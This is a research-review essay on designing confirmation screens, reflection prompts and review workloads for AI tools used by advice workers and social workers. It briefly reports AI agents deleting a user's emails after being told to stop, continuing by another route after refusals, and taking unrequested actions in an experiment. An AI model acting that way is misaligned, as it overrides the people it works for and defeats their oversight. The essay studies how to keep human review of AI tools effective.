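Undo requires no action from the adviser when the draft is right, so it suits frequent, harmless changes such as correcting the spelling in a note. A draft state lets him finish talking to the client and review the note when he has more time, although by then he may have forgotten some of what she told him. A locked field is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it is the best choice for information the tool has no good reason to change.

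Telling the chatbot to ask first does not replace any of these. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of actions by itself, to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. The adviser's confirmation step is reliable only if the file system rejects any note he has not approved, whatever the language model does.

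### What the screen should show

A bad confirmation step might read "Update record 4471? OK / Cancel". A better one for the adviser's note would look something like this:

> Save to: Ana Silva's case file, as a permanent record
>
> Who can see it: every adviser at the charity, and Ms Silva if she asks for a copy
>
> Note: "Client has a temporary job. Advised that she need not report the earnings."
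>
> What the chatbot changed: you typed "extra shifts for two months", and the draft has "a temporary job"
>
> Not verified: the chatbot found no source for "need not report the earnings"
>
> Save / Edit / Don't save

The first two lines are meant to catch slips, such as saving to the wrong file or putting a private remark where the whole office can read it. The third gives the note's exact text, because if he approved only a summary, he would be responsible for words he had never seen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the user had to approve a command without being able to see what it would do to the files. A confirmation message such as "Update record 4471" also fails to show the user what will change.

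The line about changes saves him from comparing two versions himself. This matters here because the benefits office may treat extra shifts in an existing job differently from a new job. But highlighting changes also draws his attention away from what is missing. If the note leaves out that the client gets help with rent, no highlight will point him to the omission.

The warning about the missing source is the only part of the screen that might lead him to question his belief about temporary earnings. It will work only if it is rare, because he will soon stop noticing "not verified" if the chatbot attaches it to half its sentences.

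Editing and refusing should take about as little effort as approving. If "Don't save" means that the adviser has to write the note from scratch while the next client waits, he has a strong reason to press "Save". The tool also has to stop an action when the user refuses it, rather than try another way. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several of an AI agent's requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. The paper also recommends that prompts show whether the user can reverse the action, with stronger warnings or a further confirmation if reversing it would be difficult. This would help the adviser when he sends a letter, since he can correct a note but can't get a letter back.

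### Saving to a file and sending to a client

A wrong letter causes harm quickly. The client may act on it the same day, and if it goes to the wrong address, a stranger learns about her debts. But she is also well placed to spot a mistake, because she knows that she picked up extra shifts and did not start a new job, and she may ring the charity to correct it.

A wrong note in the file can go unnoticed for much longer, because the person who knows the facts rarely reads it. The next adviser may copy the error into a letter to the benefits office. By the time someone corrects the original, other organisations may have copies.

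Before sending a letter, the adviser should check who will receive it, what it tells the client to do and by when. Before saving a record, he should check the facts and who each statement comes from, because "client says her landlord is threatening her" attributes the claim to the client, while "landlord is threatening client" states it as fact. A single "Save and send" button combines these two decisions, and he is likely to think about only one of them.

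How strict the check is should depend more on how bad an error would be, and how hard it would be to reverse, than on whether the tool is saving or sending. A text reminding a mother about Tuesday's appointment can do little harm, while a saved note that she may be neglecting her child could affect her for years.

### Why people stop reading

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a message they see repeatedly. Much of the early evidence comes from web browsers. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published data on more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about problems with a site's security certificate, but only about a third of Firefox's. One of several possible reasons is that Firefox remembered by default which sites a user had accepted, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings. In both browsers,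 users clicked past no more than a quarter of warnings about malicious software and fake sites, so they had not learned to ignore every warning.

Doctors have the same problem with software that warns them about allergies or drug interactions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many overrides are correct, for example when a patient has safely taken the same two drugs together for years. But a doctor who has dismissed twenty useless alerts may dismiss a useful one too, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue.

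In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. The researchers found no sign that clinicians responded less to a new alert as the months passed. In that study, acceptance depended on how many alerts a clinician got at once and how often they repeated, which is encouraging because a designer can change both.

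The most direct recent evidence comes from AI agents that write code. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, used to ask by default before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. To find out whether people were checking, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and secretly replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

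Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people might look harder when their own files are at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which should have made them more careful than usual. Real users could do much better than 13.6% and still miss most dangerous commands.

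*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how the same people's reviewing changed over months, which single-session experiments can't do. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews in about seven months. The study split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between them. With each reviewer's history divided into ten stages, comments per review fell by 22% from the first stage to the last.

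Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but admit that the agents may have improved. All four of the main agents were updated during the period. The fall in comments is weaker evidence against this than they suggest, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. Their best evidence is that approval rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, whereas better code should have raised it for new and experienced reviewers alike. Over the same months, approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

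### Whether fewer prompts would help

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. It compares two hypothetical versions of a coding agent's safeguards. In the first, a person has to approve five actions and reads each request properly. In the second, the person has to approve hundreds, and by the three-hundredth they approve a malicious action without looking.

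People who get too many requests may also switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of the users it examined had bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. An adviser usually couldn't change his chatbot's settings, but he could start approving every note at the end of the day without opening it.

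Yan's experiment gives reason not to expect too much from fewer confirmation requests. Its 113 participants had no software background, so they are closer to the adviser than programmers are. They supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action. Others first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about actions in four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

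| | Approved each action | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions that went ahead | 40% | 60% |

Participants who set rules got about 40% fewer confirmation requests, but let more unrequested actions through. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Setting rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risky actions. But the two designs differed in several ways, so the number of requests may not have affected the result.

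People who judged every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Fatigue is also a poor explanation for this, since they saw only 18 requests. Some had probably lost track of what the user had asked for, or thought the agent was being helpful. A confirmation step for someone like the adviser therefore needs to appear rarely and show what he originally asked the tool to do.

People's responses also seem to depend on what they are approving. Anthropic reports that the same users who refuse 3% of Claude's requests to run a command reject 39% of its plans. Plans are more open to disagreement, so the two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of vigilance. But it is easier to have an opinion about "first I'll rewrite the login page" than about a line of code. The adviser may likewise engage more with one substantive question, such as "Tell her not to report the extra pay?", than with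 separate confirmations for the date, the heading and the file name.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes another pattern in Anthropic's data. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, perhaps because they have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble. That works for a programmer who recognises when something is going wrong, but is less promising for an adviser who does not know the rule.

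Other proposals are meant to keep reviewers alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests deliberately slowing people down, moving them between tasks and flagging low-quality approvals. Yu and colleagues suggest taking a second look when one person approves many drafts in a row. But long runs of approvals also occur when the tool is accurate. If 1% of drafts contain an error, there is a 37% chance that the next hundred contain none, and a reviewer would be right to approve them all.

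A better test is to plant errors, as the vendor did with the dangerous commands. The charity could occasionally show an adviser a draft with a known mistake and see whether he corrects it, while keeping the false version out of real files. Unlike the approval rate, this measures the share of errors he catches. The test would seem like a trap if his manager used the results to discipline him, so the charity should use them to change the tool or the workload instead.

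### The time it takes to catch one error

In a hypothetical example, a charity's tool drafts 1,000 notes and staff spend two minutes reviewing each one. The charity then gets a tool that makes fewer errors, and staff pay less attention because the drafts are nearly always right.

| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 50 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Share of errors that staff catch | 60% | 30% |
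| Errors caught | 30 | 3 |
| Errors saved to files | 20 | 7 |
| Total review time | 2,000 minutes | 2,000 minutes |
| Review time per error caught | 67 minutes | 667 minutes |

Clients are better off with the new tool because errors in their files fall from 20 to 7 per thousand notes. Almost none of this improvement is due to the reviewers. Without any review, the new tool would have put 10 errors in the files, half as many as the old tool with review. If staff had stayed as careful as before, only 4 errors would have got through, so their loss of attention let through three more.

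If *v* is the time spent on each draft, *e* the share of drafts with an error and *c* the share of those errors that staff catch, then

review time per error caught = *v* ÷ (*e* × *c*)

With the new tool, this is 2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.3), or about 667 minutes. The charity now has to decide whether preventing one average error is worth eleven hours of an adviser's time. It clearly is if the error leads to a client losing her home, but clearly isn't if the error is a misspelt street name in an internal note. Since the answer depends on the kind of draft, there is reason not to have one rule for everything the tool produces.

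Suppose the charity stops asking staff to confirm 800 routine notes, and they spend the same 2,000 minutes on the other 200, at ten minutes each. If those 200 contain seven of the ten errors, and careful review catches 80% of those seven, staff catch between five and six errors instead of three. The errors they catch are probably also the more harmful ones.

This works only if the charity can tell which drafts are risky. Sorting drafts by what they will do is more dependable than using the model's own confidence, which Xu and colleagues' experiment showed is not a safe guide. Confirmation makes sense for a letter that tells a client to do something by a deadline, a change to her payments, an allegation about another person, or anything the charity can't take back. Undo is enough for reformatting a note or filling in the date of a call. For ordinary case notes, the tool could save most of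 the text as a draft and ask the adviser to confirm only his advice and the facts it depended on.

The charity would still need to check a random sample of the 800 unconfirmed notes, or it might not notice if a model update or rule change made the tool worse. A sample of 100 would usually contain no errors, because only three of the new tool's ten errors are in the 800 routine notes. If the tool became as bad as the old one, and the same share of its errors fell in routine notes, the sample would contain about two on average, but sometimes none. One sample therefore couldn't reliably show a decline, so the charity would need to combine samples from several batches of notes.

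### AI-drafted case notes in social work

Social workers are among the largest groups of public staff who now face this choice. Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* lists transcription software and tools that help with case records among those they use most often. A typical tool records a conversation with a family, transcribes it and drafts a summary for the file. According to *Building better frontline services* (2026), a UK government team piloted one such tool, Minute, in 22 councils during 2025, and the Ministry of Justice extended a version of it to 1,000 probation officers that October.

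The social worker has an advantage over the adviser in the invented case because she was in the room and heard what people said. She can spot a false statement about the visit without looking up any rule, but small changes of meaning are harder to notice. If a mother says "some days I feel I can't cope" and the draft has "mother is unable to cope", a tired social worker may well read it as a fair summary. She could check it against the recording, but listening again would take as long as the visit.

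The amount of checking seems to vary widely. *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, published by Local Government Lawyer, reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied how 39 social workers at 17 local authorities used AI transcription tools. Writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) reports that the social workers spent anywhere from a few minutes to several hours checking, and that it is unclear how well the checks work. A council that counts only the time saved on typing could therefore greatly overestimate the benefit.

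Part of the reason may be that nobody has told social workers what the confirmation step is for. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that they take full responsibility for the tools but differ widely in what they understand by "human in the loop". Someone who thinks she is confirming the names and dates will check much more quickly than someone who thinks she is vouching for every sentence. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors. This comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone if councils also expect them to see more families in the time the tool is supposed to save.

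The tool could help by linking each sentence of the draft to the moment in the recording it came from, much as the court reviewers could click through to a page in the case file. The social worker could then play ten seconds of audio for the few sentences that matter most. She would still have to remember anything important that the draft left out.

### The debt advice letters

A trial by the Money Advice Trust, which runs the British debt advice service National Debtline, gives some idea of how often such drafts are wrong. After each call, the client gets a letter confirming the advice. Until now, software has generated these letters from standard text. The Trust's *Using AI to personalise customers' “Confirmation of Advice” letters* (2026) describes an AI model that drafts a personal letter from the call transcript. In two pilots, each with 20 advisers, the model drafted 561 letters and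 the advisers judged them.

| Advisers' answers | First pilot (191 letters) | Second pilot (370 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| The letter repeated the advice correctly | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| Something was missing | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Something was there that should not have been | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Some wording was inaccurate or confusing | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| No problem on any of the four questions | 34.6% | 46.2% |

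The Money Advice Trust reports that advisers judged over 45% of the draft letters ready to send without changes, and a further 47% to need no more than two or three minutes of editing. The figures don't show how many letters clients received unaltered.

The small edits were often important. In the second pilot, nearly one letter in five did not repeat the advice correctly, yet advisers rated only 7.3% as unsuitable even with a quick edit. If those ratings cover the same letters, advisers rated more than one in ten as ready to send or quick to fix even though the advice in them was wrong. An adviser can change "you should apply for bankruptcy" to "you could consider bankruptcy" in a few seconds, but the client would be in serious trouble if the adviser didn't make that change.

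At this error rate, a confirmation step is easily worthwhile. If each check takes two minutes and advisers catch 60% of the letters that misreport the advice, they spend about 18 minutes checking for each such letter they catch. The two-minute and 60% figures are invented, but the 18-minute result would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

The pilot's conditions were also unusually good for catching errors. The advisers had given the advice themselves, so they could compare the letter with what they remembered, and they knew their job was to find faults. An adviser who clears thirty letters on a Friday afternoon will remember less of each call and take less care. He is also checking only whether the letter matches the call, so if he gave the client the wrong advice, he will approve a letter that repeats it accurately.

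The second pilot improved on everything except omissions, which stayed at 13.2%. Advisers noticed omissions when they filled in a form with a question about missing content. A confirmation screen that shows only the finished letter has no such prompt, so listing the topics from the call beside the letter might help. The Trust has not yet decided how much human oversight the final system will have.

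### Supervisor approval in Caddy

Caddy, the Citizens Advice tool, asks someone who knows more than the adviser to confirm its answers. Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* explains that Caddy sends a draft answer to a supervisor, who has a box for edits and two buttons, thumbs up and thumbs down. If the supervisor approves, the adviser gets the answer with any context the supervisor has added. If not, the adviser gets the supervisor's comments instead, according to *Introducing Caddy*.

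UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that, in a trial covering more than 1,000 calls, supervisors passed on 80% of Caddy's answers without revisions, usually within four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

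None of these figures measures accuracy. The government's own summary, *Caddy*, drops the words "to say" and states that advisers were 1.5 times more likely to resolve the client's issue. Stanford Justice Innovation goes further and treats the 80% as the share of correct answers. But a supervisor may reword a correct answer because it sounds cold, or approve a wrong one because others are waiting, so the true share could be higher or lower. Confidence is an especially weak substitute for accuracy, given that the trainee clinicians in Leroy and colleagues' study became more confident but less accurate when they used their tool.

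The trial's random assignment would have made a proper test fairly easy. Benefits specialists could have marked a sample of the advice that clients received in both groups, without knowing which advisers had used Caddy. The trial is still good evidence that advisers liked the tool and got answers faster. Supervisors also changed or rejected about one answer in five, which is mildly reassuring because it means they were not approving everything automatically.

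Supervisors' time limits how far this design can spread. According to SCVO, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice defended the supervisor's check as a crucial safeguard when asked whether the money would be better spent on training advisers, but he said the charity planned to automate answers that were consistently correct. One idea is a bank of answers that experts vet once and advisers can then use without asking again. This is a good use of specialists' time if many clients have the same question. But someone has to update the bank when the rules change, and advisers have to recognise whether a client's case really matches one in the bank.

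The team has also explored letting advisers approve low-risk answers themselves, but this has a similar problem. An adviser who doesn't know about the 30-day rule may think a question about two months of extra shifts is low-risk. It would be safer for supervisors to decide in advance which topics count as low-risk.

The check may have become less strict. Caddy's original design sent every answer to a supervisor. The tool now supports more than 40 local offices, and *Building better frontline services* describes it as sending answers for human checks "when needed". The trial tested the original design, so its results may not apply if some answers now skip the supervisor.

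### Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer catches 60% of errors and a second catches 60% of the rest, the second would find 12 of the 20 errors that the first one missed in the example with the old tool. That would take another 2,000 minutes, or 167 minutes per error, compared with 67 for the first reviewer. With the new tool and less attentive staff, the second reviewer would catch about two errors and spend nearly 16 hours on each.

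Even these figures are too optimistic, because they are calculated as if the errors the first reviewer missed were no harder to spot than any others. Both reviewers read the same fluent draft beside the same quotation, so a mistake that looks right to one will often look right to the other. Each may also check less carefully because someone else is checking.

Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how much two reviewers' errors can overlap, although its second reviewer was software. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the software blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or about 5%. The software caught many more of the testers' errors, stopping 800 commands that they had approved.

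An automated second reviewer isn't always the better choice. In Yan's experiment, about 46% of the unrequested actions went ahead under automated review, slightly more than when people judged every action themselves. A second language model checking the adviser's chatbot might also miss its errors, particularly if both learned from the same out-of-date web pages.

A second reviewer is more useful if they know something the first does not. In Caddy's original design, the supervisor knows the rules but never meets the client, and sees only the question that the adviser typed. If the adviser, who may not know the rules, forgets to mention that the client gets help with rent, the supervisor can approve an answer that is correct but incomplete. The adviser is then even less likely to question it because an expert has checked it. To avoid this, the screen could prompt the supervisor to confirm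 the rule and the adviser to confirm the facts it depends on. The client could check the facts too, if the adviser read the note back to her before saving it.

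## Prompting users to reflect

A reflection prompt is a question or task that asks the adviser to think about the case or the suggestion before he goes on. An example is "What other help does she get that depends on her income?", which he can't answer with a yes. A confirmation step, such as "Save this note?", only requires his approval, which he can give without thinking.

A cognitive forcing function is a feature designed to make users think before they proceed. It can be a reflection prompt that they cannot skip, but it doesn't have to ask them anything. For example, a chatbot can delay its answer by 30 seconds. A reflection prompt that users can scroll past is not a forcing function. Even a compulsory question can't guarantee thought, because users can type "n/a" and carry on.

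### What a prompt can ask about

A prompt can be about the case, the suggestion or the user's own reasoning. These are possible wordings for the adviser, who has just seen "No, temporary earnings do not count":

| Target | Sample wording | What it might bring to light |
|---|---|---|
| The case | "Does she get any other help that depends on her income, such as help with rent?" | A fact he did not type in |
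| The suggestion | "This answer assumes that the benefit ignores temporary earnings. Where does the guide say so?" | That the answer has no source |
| His own reasoning | "Are you relying on a rule you have read, something a colleague told you or a guess?" | That he does not know the rule |

None of these questions mentions the 30-day rule, so they help only if they lead him to do something, such as ask the client, open the guide or ring a specialist. The question about rent is the easiest to act on because the client can answer it in seconds, and it is the only one that directly raises something the chatbot left out. The question about the source takes longer because he has to find the right page and understand it.

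Asking the adviser about his own reasoning works only if he notices that he is guessing. He may not notice, as clinicians in Leroy and colleagues' study felt no less sure after a wrong suggestion than after a right one. He might also truthfully say that he is relying on the chatbot's explanation, and consider this a good enough reason.

### Fast and slow thinking

Most of this research is based on dual-process theory, made famous by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic and uses mental shortcuts, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. People use System 1 for most everyday decisions because it is quick and usually good enough.

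In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) use dual-process theory to explain why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. They think that people rarely study each explanation, and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. A forcing function is meant to interrupt that shortcut at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and having the doctor explicitly rule out an alternative.

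The theory has limits, some of which Buçinca and colleagues point out. Fast thinking often works well, particularly for experts, who recognise patterns they have seen many times. A benefits specialist who instantly says "report it" does not need 30 seconds to reflect. Some psychologists also doubt that thinking divides neatly into two kinds. If they are right, forcing functions could still work, but it would be harder to predict which ones will.

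The bigger problem is that non-specialist staff can't work out a missing fact by thinking more slowly. The medical research that inspired these designs suggests that doctors often misdiagnose patients because they put the information together badly, not because they lack knowledge. The adviser, however, doesn't know the 30-day rule. He could think about temporary earnings for ten minutes without discovering it, and he might even come up with more reasons why the chatbot's "no" seems fair.

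### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions on 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants saw a photo of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. They chose the ingredient and its replacement from separate lists of about ten.

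The researchers simulated the AI so that they could decide when it was wrong. On a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one. There were six conditions:

| Condition | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photo and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestions straight away, with the estimated cut in carbohydrate and similarity in flavour |
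| Explanation with uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand (forcing) | The suggestions and explanation only if they clicked a button |
| Update (forcing) | The suggestions and explanation after they had given an answer, which they could then change |
| Wait (forcing) | A message that the AI was processing the image, then the suggestions and explanation after 30 seconds |

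Each participant worked with two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each, including three where the AI was wrong. The researchers combined the results for the two explanation designs and for the three forcing designs:

| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
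| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

(For "when the AI was wrong", the first column shows how people without AI did on the same questions.)

The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the first choice from 64% to 48%, and participants were more than three times as likely to remove the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. Both differences were statistically significant. But people who had never seen the AI still did much better on these questions, so the forcing designs recovered only a little under half of the performance lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. The share who followed the AI's whole wrong suggestion, including the replacement, fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. The on-demand, update and wait designs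 did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show which is best.

The forcing designs also did not make people more accurate overall. Participants using them did 19 percentage points better when the AI was wrong, but about the same in total, so they probably did worse when it was right. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, the table implies that after a correct suggestion, participants removed the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time in the explanation designs and 67% in the forcing designs, which is about 5 points lower.

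At those rates, forcing raises accuracy only if the tool is right less than about 79% of the time, because 21% of 19 points is about the same as 79% of 5. The same calculation for people who got both choices right gives about 56%. The gap between these figures is a good reason not to rely on either, and both depend on small differences in overall accuracy that could be due to chance. But the pattern is what one would expect if the forcing designs made people warier of all suggestions, right or wrong.

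The results also don't prove that participants thought harder. In the on-demand design, a participant who never clicked the button couldn't follow a wrong suggestion, so overreliance would fall without any extra thought. In the wait design, people may have used the 30 seconds to reach their own answer, as the researchers hoped, or they may not have thought about the task at all.

People gave the forcing designs lower ratings, but the difference was smaller than the paper's abstract implies. They rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the explanation designs (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted them a little less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but neither difference was significant. They found the two kinds of design almost equally difficult. The paper's claim of a trade-off also relies on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people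 did worst with the designs they trusted and liked more.

### Who gains least

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing functions might mainly help people who were already doing well. They asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition, and split them into two halves. On questions where the AI was wrong, moving from the explanation designs to the forcing designs changed the results as follows:

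| | People who enjoy effortful thinking more | People who enjoy it less |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% to 29% | 9% to 26% |
| Got both choices right | 2% to 11% | 3% to 6% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient to remove | 77% to 57% | 50% to 37% |

The researchers conclude that forcing functions give more benefit to people who enjoy thinking, and could widen the gap between them and people who enjoy it less. The second row is their best evidence, because only the first group's gain was significant. But both groups improved significantly, and by similar amounts, at removing the right ingredient. The researchers also tested each group separately, and a significant gain in only one group doesn't prove that the gains differ. The worry about unequal benefit is reasonable, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

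People who enjoy effortful thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the explanation designs, while people who enjoy it less rated the two about the same. A charity that asks its staff for their opinions might therefore get the most complaints from the people the prompts help most.

How much a prompt to reflect helps non-specialist staff may depend more on what they know than on what they enjoy. A prompt that adds no information can at best bring someone back to the answer they would have given without the tool. In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, wrong suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy by about 45 percentage points on easy questions and 9 on hard ones, so a perfect prompt could recover at most those amounts. Such prompts therefore help least on the subjects that staff know least about, where they are also least able to spot a wrong answer.

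The meal task was relatively favorable to forcing functions in this respect because participants already had some knowledge for the prompt to bring out. Most people know something about which foods are high in carbohydrate, and participants without AI removed the right ingredient from a list of ten about half the time.

### Asking about assumptions or about "what if"

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of question in a preprint. Their 214 participants, from the UK and the US, reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, they saw the AI's plan (a list of the steps it would follow) and the resulting draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps.

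Participants first rated how ready the work was to use. Then, depending on their group, they answered one kind of question, both kinds or none:

- The assumptions group picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by choosing from a list or by writing their own answer.
- The "what if" group picked the most important step and said how the result would change if that step failed or were different.

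Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted it as overreliance when a participant accepted the work even though the plan contained an error.

The main comparisons came out like this:

| Comparison | Result | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, assumptions or "what if" | Lower with assumptions | Yes |
| Overreliance, any kind of question or no questions | Lowest with assumptions, highest with "what if" | No |
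| Underreliance, between any two groups | Lowest with assumptions, highest with no questions | No |
| Mental effort of the questions, assumptions or both kinds | Lower with assumptions | Yes |
| Mental effort of the questions, assumptions or "what if" | Lower with assumptions | No |
| Helpfulness, both kinds or one kind | Higher with both | Yes |
| Helpfulness, "what if" or assumptions | Higher with "what if" | No |

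Mental load over the whole task did not differ significantly between the four groups. So asking about assumptions worked better than asking "what if" without making the task noticeably harder. Participants who got both kinds of question found them the most helpful, but did not rely on wrong plans significantly less than any other group.

The assumptions group relied on wrong plans less than the group without questions, but that difference could be chance. Harm from the "what if" questions might partly explain the gap between the two kinds of question, because people who are busy imagining how a plan might change could easily overlook what is wrong with it now.

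The paper also contradicts itself. In the main text, the assumptions group was the most accurate at judging whether the work contained an error. In an appendix that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, this group was the least accurate, at 33% compared with 52% for people without questions. The two rankings of the four groups are exact opposites. The appendix also implies that people found tasks with errors easier to judge, while the main text says they found them harder. The most likely explanation is that the appendix's model predicted wrong judgments instead of right ones, in which case 33% would be the assumptions group's error rate. Until Ghosh and colleagues clear this up, the result is weak support for using assumption questions.

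Interviews with 12 other people give a better idea of how the questions might help. One participant had skimmed the draft and did not know how to start checking it. They went back to a particular step because of the assumptions question and noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that was not in the source. Participants also often returned to source material they had paid little attention to before. For the adviser, that would mean opening the claimants' guide.

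One interviewee, however, said that the "what if" questions interrupted their thinking, and another found the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful" when the AI's reasoning was already clear. Two of the 12 would rather have neither type of question in their everyday tools.

The adviser's chatbot could use the assumptions question by offering him a choice: "This answer assumes that (a) the benefit ignores temporary earnings, (b) she earns less than a set limit, or (c) I don't know." If he picks the first option, he has identified what to look up. A "what if" question, such as "What if the extra shifts became permanent?", could distract him from the problem, because he might decide that permanent earnings would count and feel reassured that her current extra earnings do not.

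### When the AI writes the questions

A charity can write general reflection prompts in advance, but only the chatbot can produce a question about each individual answer, and it may get the question wrong as well as the answer.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports an experiment on diabetes management in which 108 people chose between meals. Participants answered each of 20 questions three times: alone, after seeing the AI's suggestion, and again with one of six kinds of support, such as a written explanation or the AI's confidence. One group got questions from the AI that prompted them to think about its suggestion. Another group had to rate their own confidence and estimate the AI's, a prompt to think about their own reasoning.

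Neither of these groups became significantly more accurate, whereas the group that saw the AI's confidence did. The researchers say that both kinds of support encouraged reflection but may have lowered performance, perhaps because they took more effort. The results don't establish that performance fell, and with only 18 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real improvement.

It is unclear how the AI's questions affected trust. The paper's text says trust fell significantly in the group that was asked them, but its results table gives those figures for a group that saw a chart of past performance. The paper also contradicts itself on whether the questions helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. In a separate comparison, participants found the AI's questions significantly less easy and less useful than a plain written explanation.

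The participants' comments are more informative. One complained that the AI "kept saying that there was pizza on the plate" when there was none. Another said that the mistake made them want to pick the other meal. These participants caught the error because they could see the plate. If the adviser's chatbot asked "Since temporary earnings are exempt, has she told you when the shifts end?", he would have no such visible sign of the mistake. The question presents the mistake as settled fact, and answering it would distract him from checking.

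Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had more success with questions. Their 204 participants judged whether statements on divisive social topics were logical, with either an explanation from an AI, the same sort of information phrased as a question, or no help. People who got questions were significantly better at spotting flawed statements than either other group.

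Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, gives an example from the experiment. A statement claims that governments cannot create equality of opportunity, because Britain repealed an equality bill. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill means that no other government action could work. This question points to the gap in the argument but lets the reader draw the conclusion.

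The experiment differs from the adviser's situation in two ways. The AI was always right, so the study can't show whether questions help people resist a wrong suggestion. A cleverly worded question might lead them to the wrong answer just as effectively. Participants could also find a flaw in logic by rereading the statement, but the adviser can't find the 30-day rule by rereading "temporary earnings do not count".

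### After weeks of use

All these experiments were short, whereas an adviser might see the same prompt thousands of times. The meal task took about 15 minutes and Ghosh and colleagues' sessions took about an hour. Chen and colleagues list short-term use as a limitation of the diabetes study.

Prompts probably lose some of their effect with repetition, because people get used to questions as well as to warnings. An adviser who has typed "she gets no other help" forty times may type it the next time without asking. The 30-second wait has an additional weakness, because the researchers in the meal experiment added it on purpose but displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. Staff who found out that their chatbot's delay was artificial might reasonably resent it.

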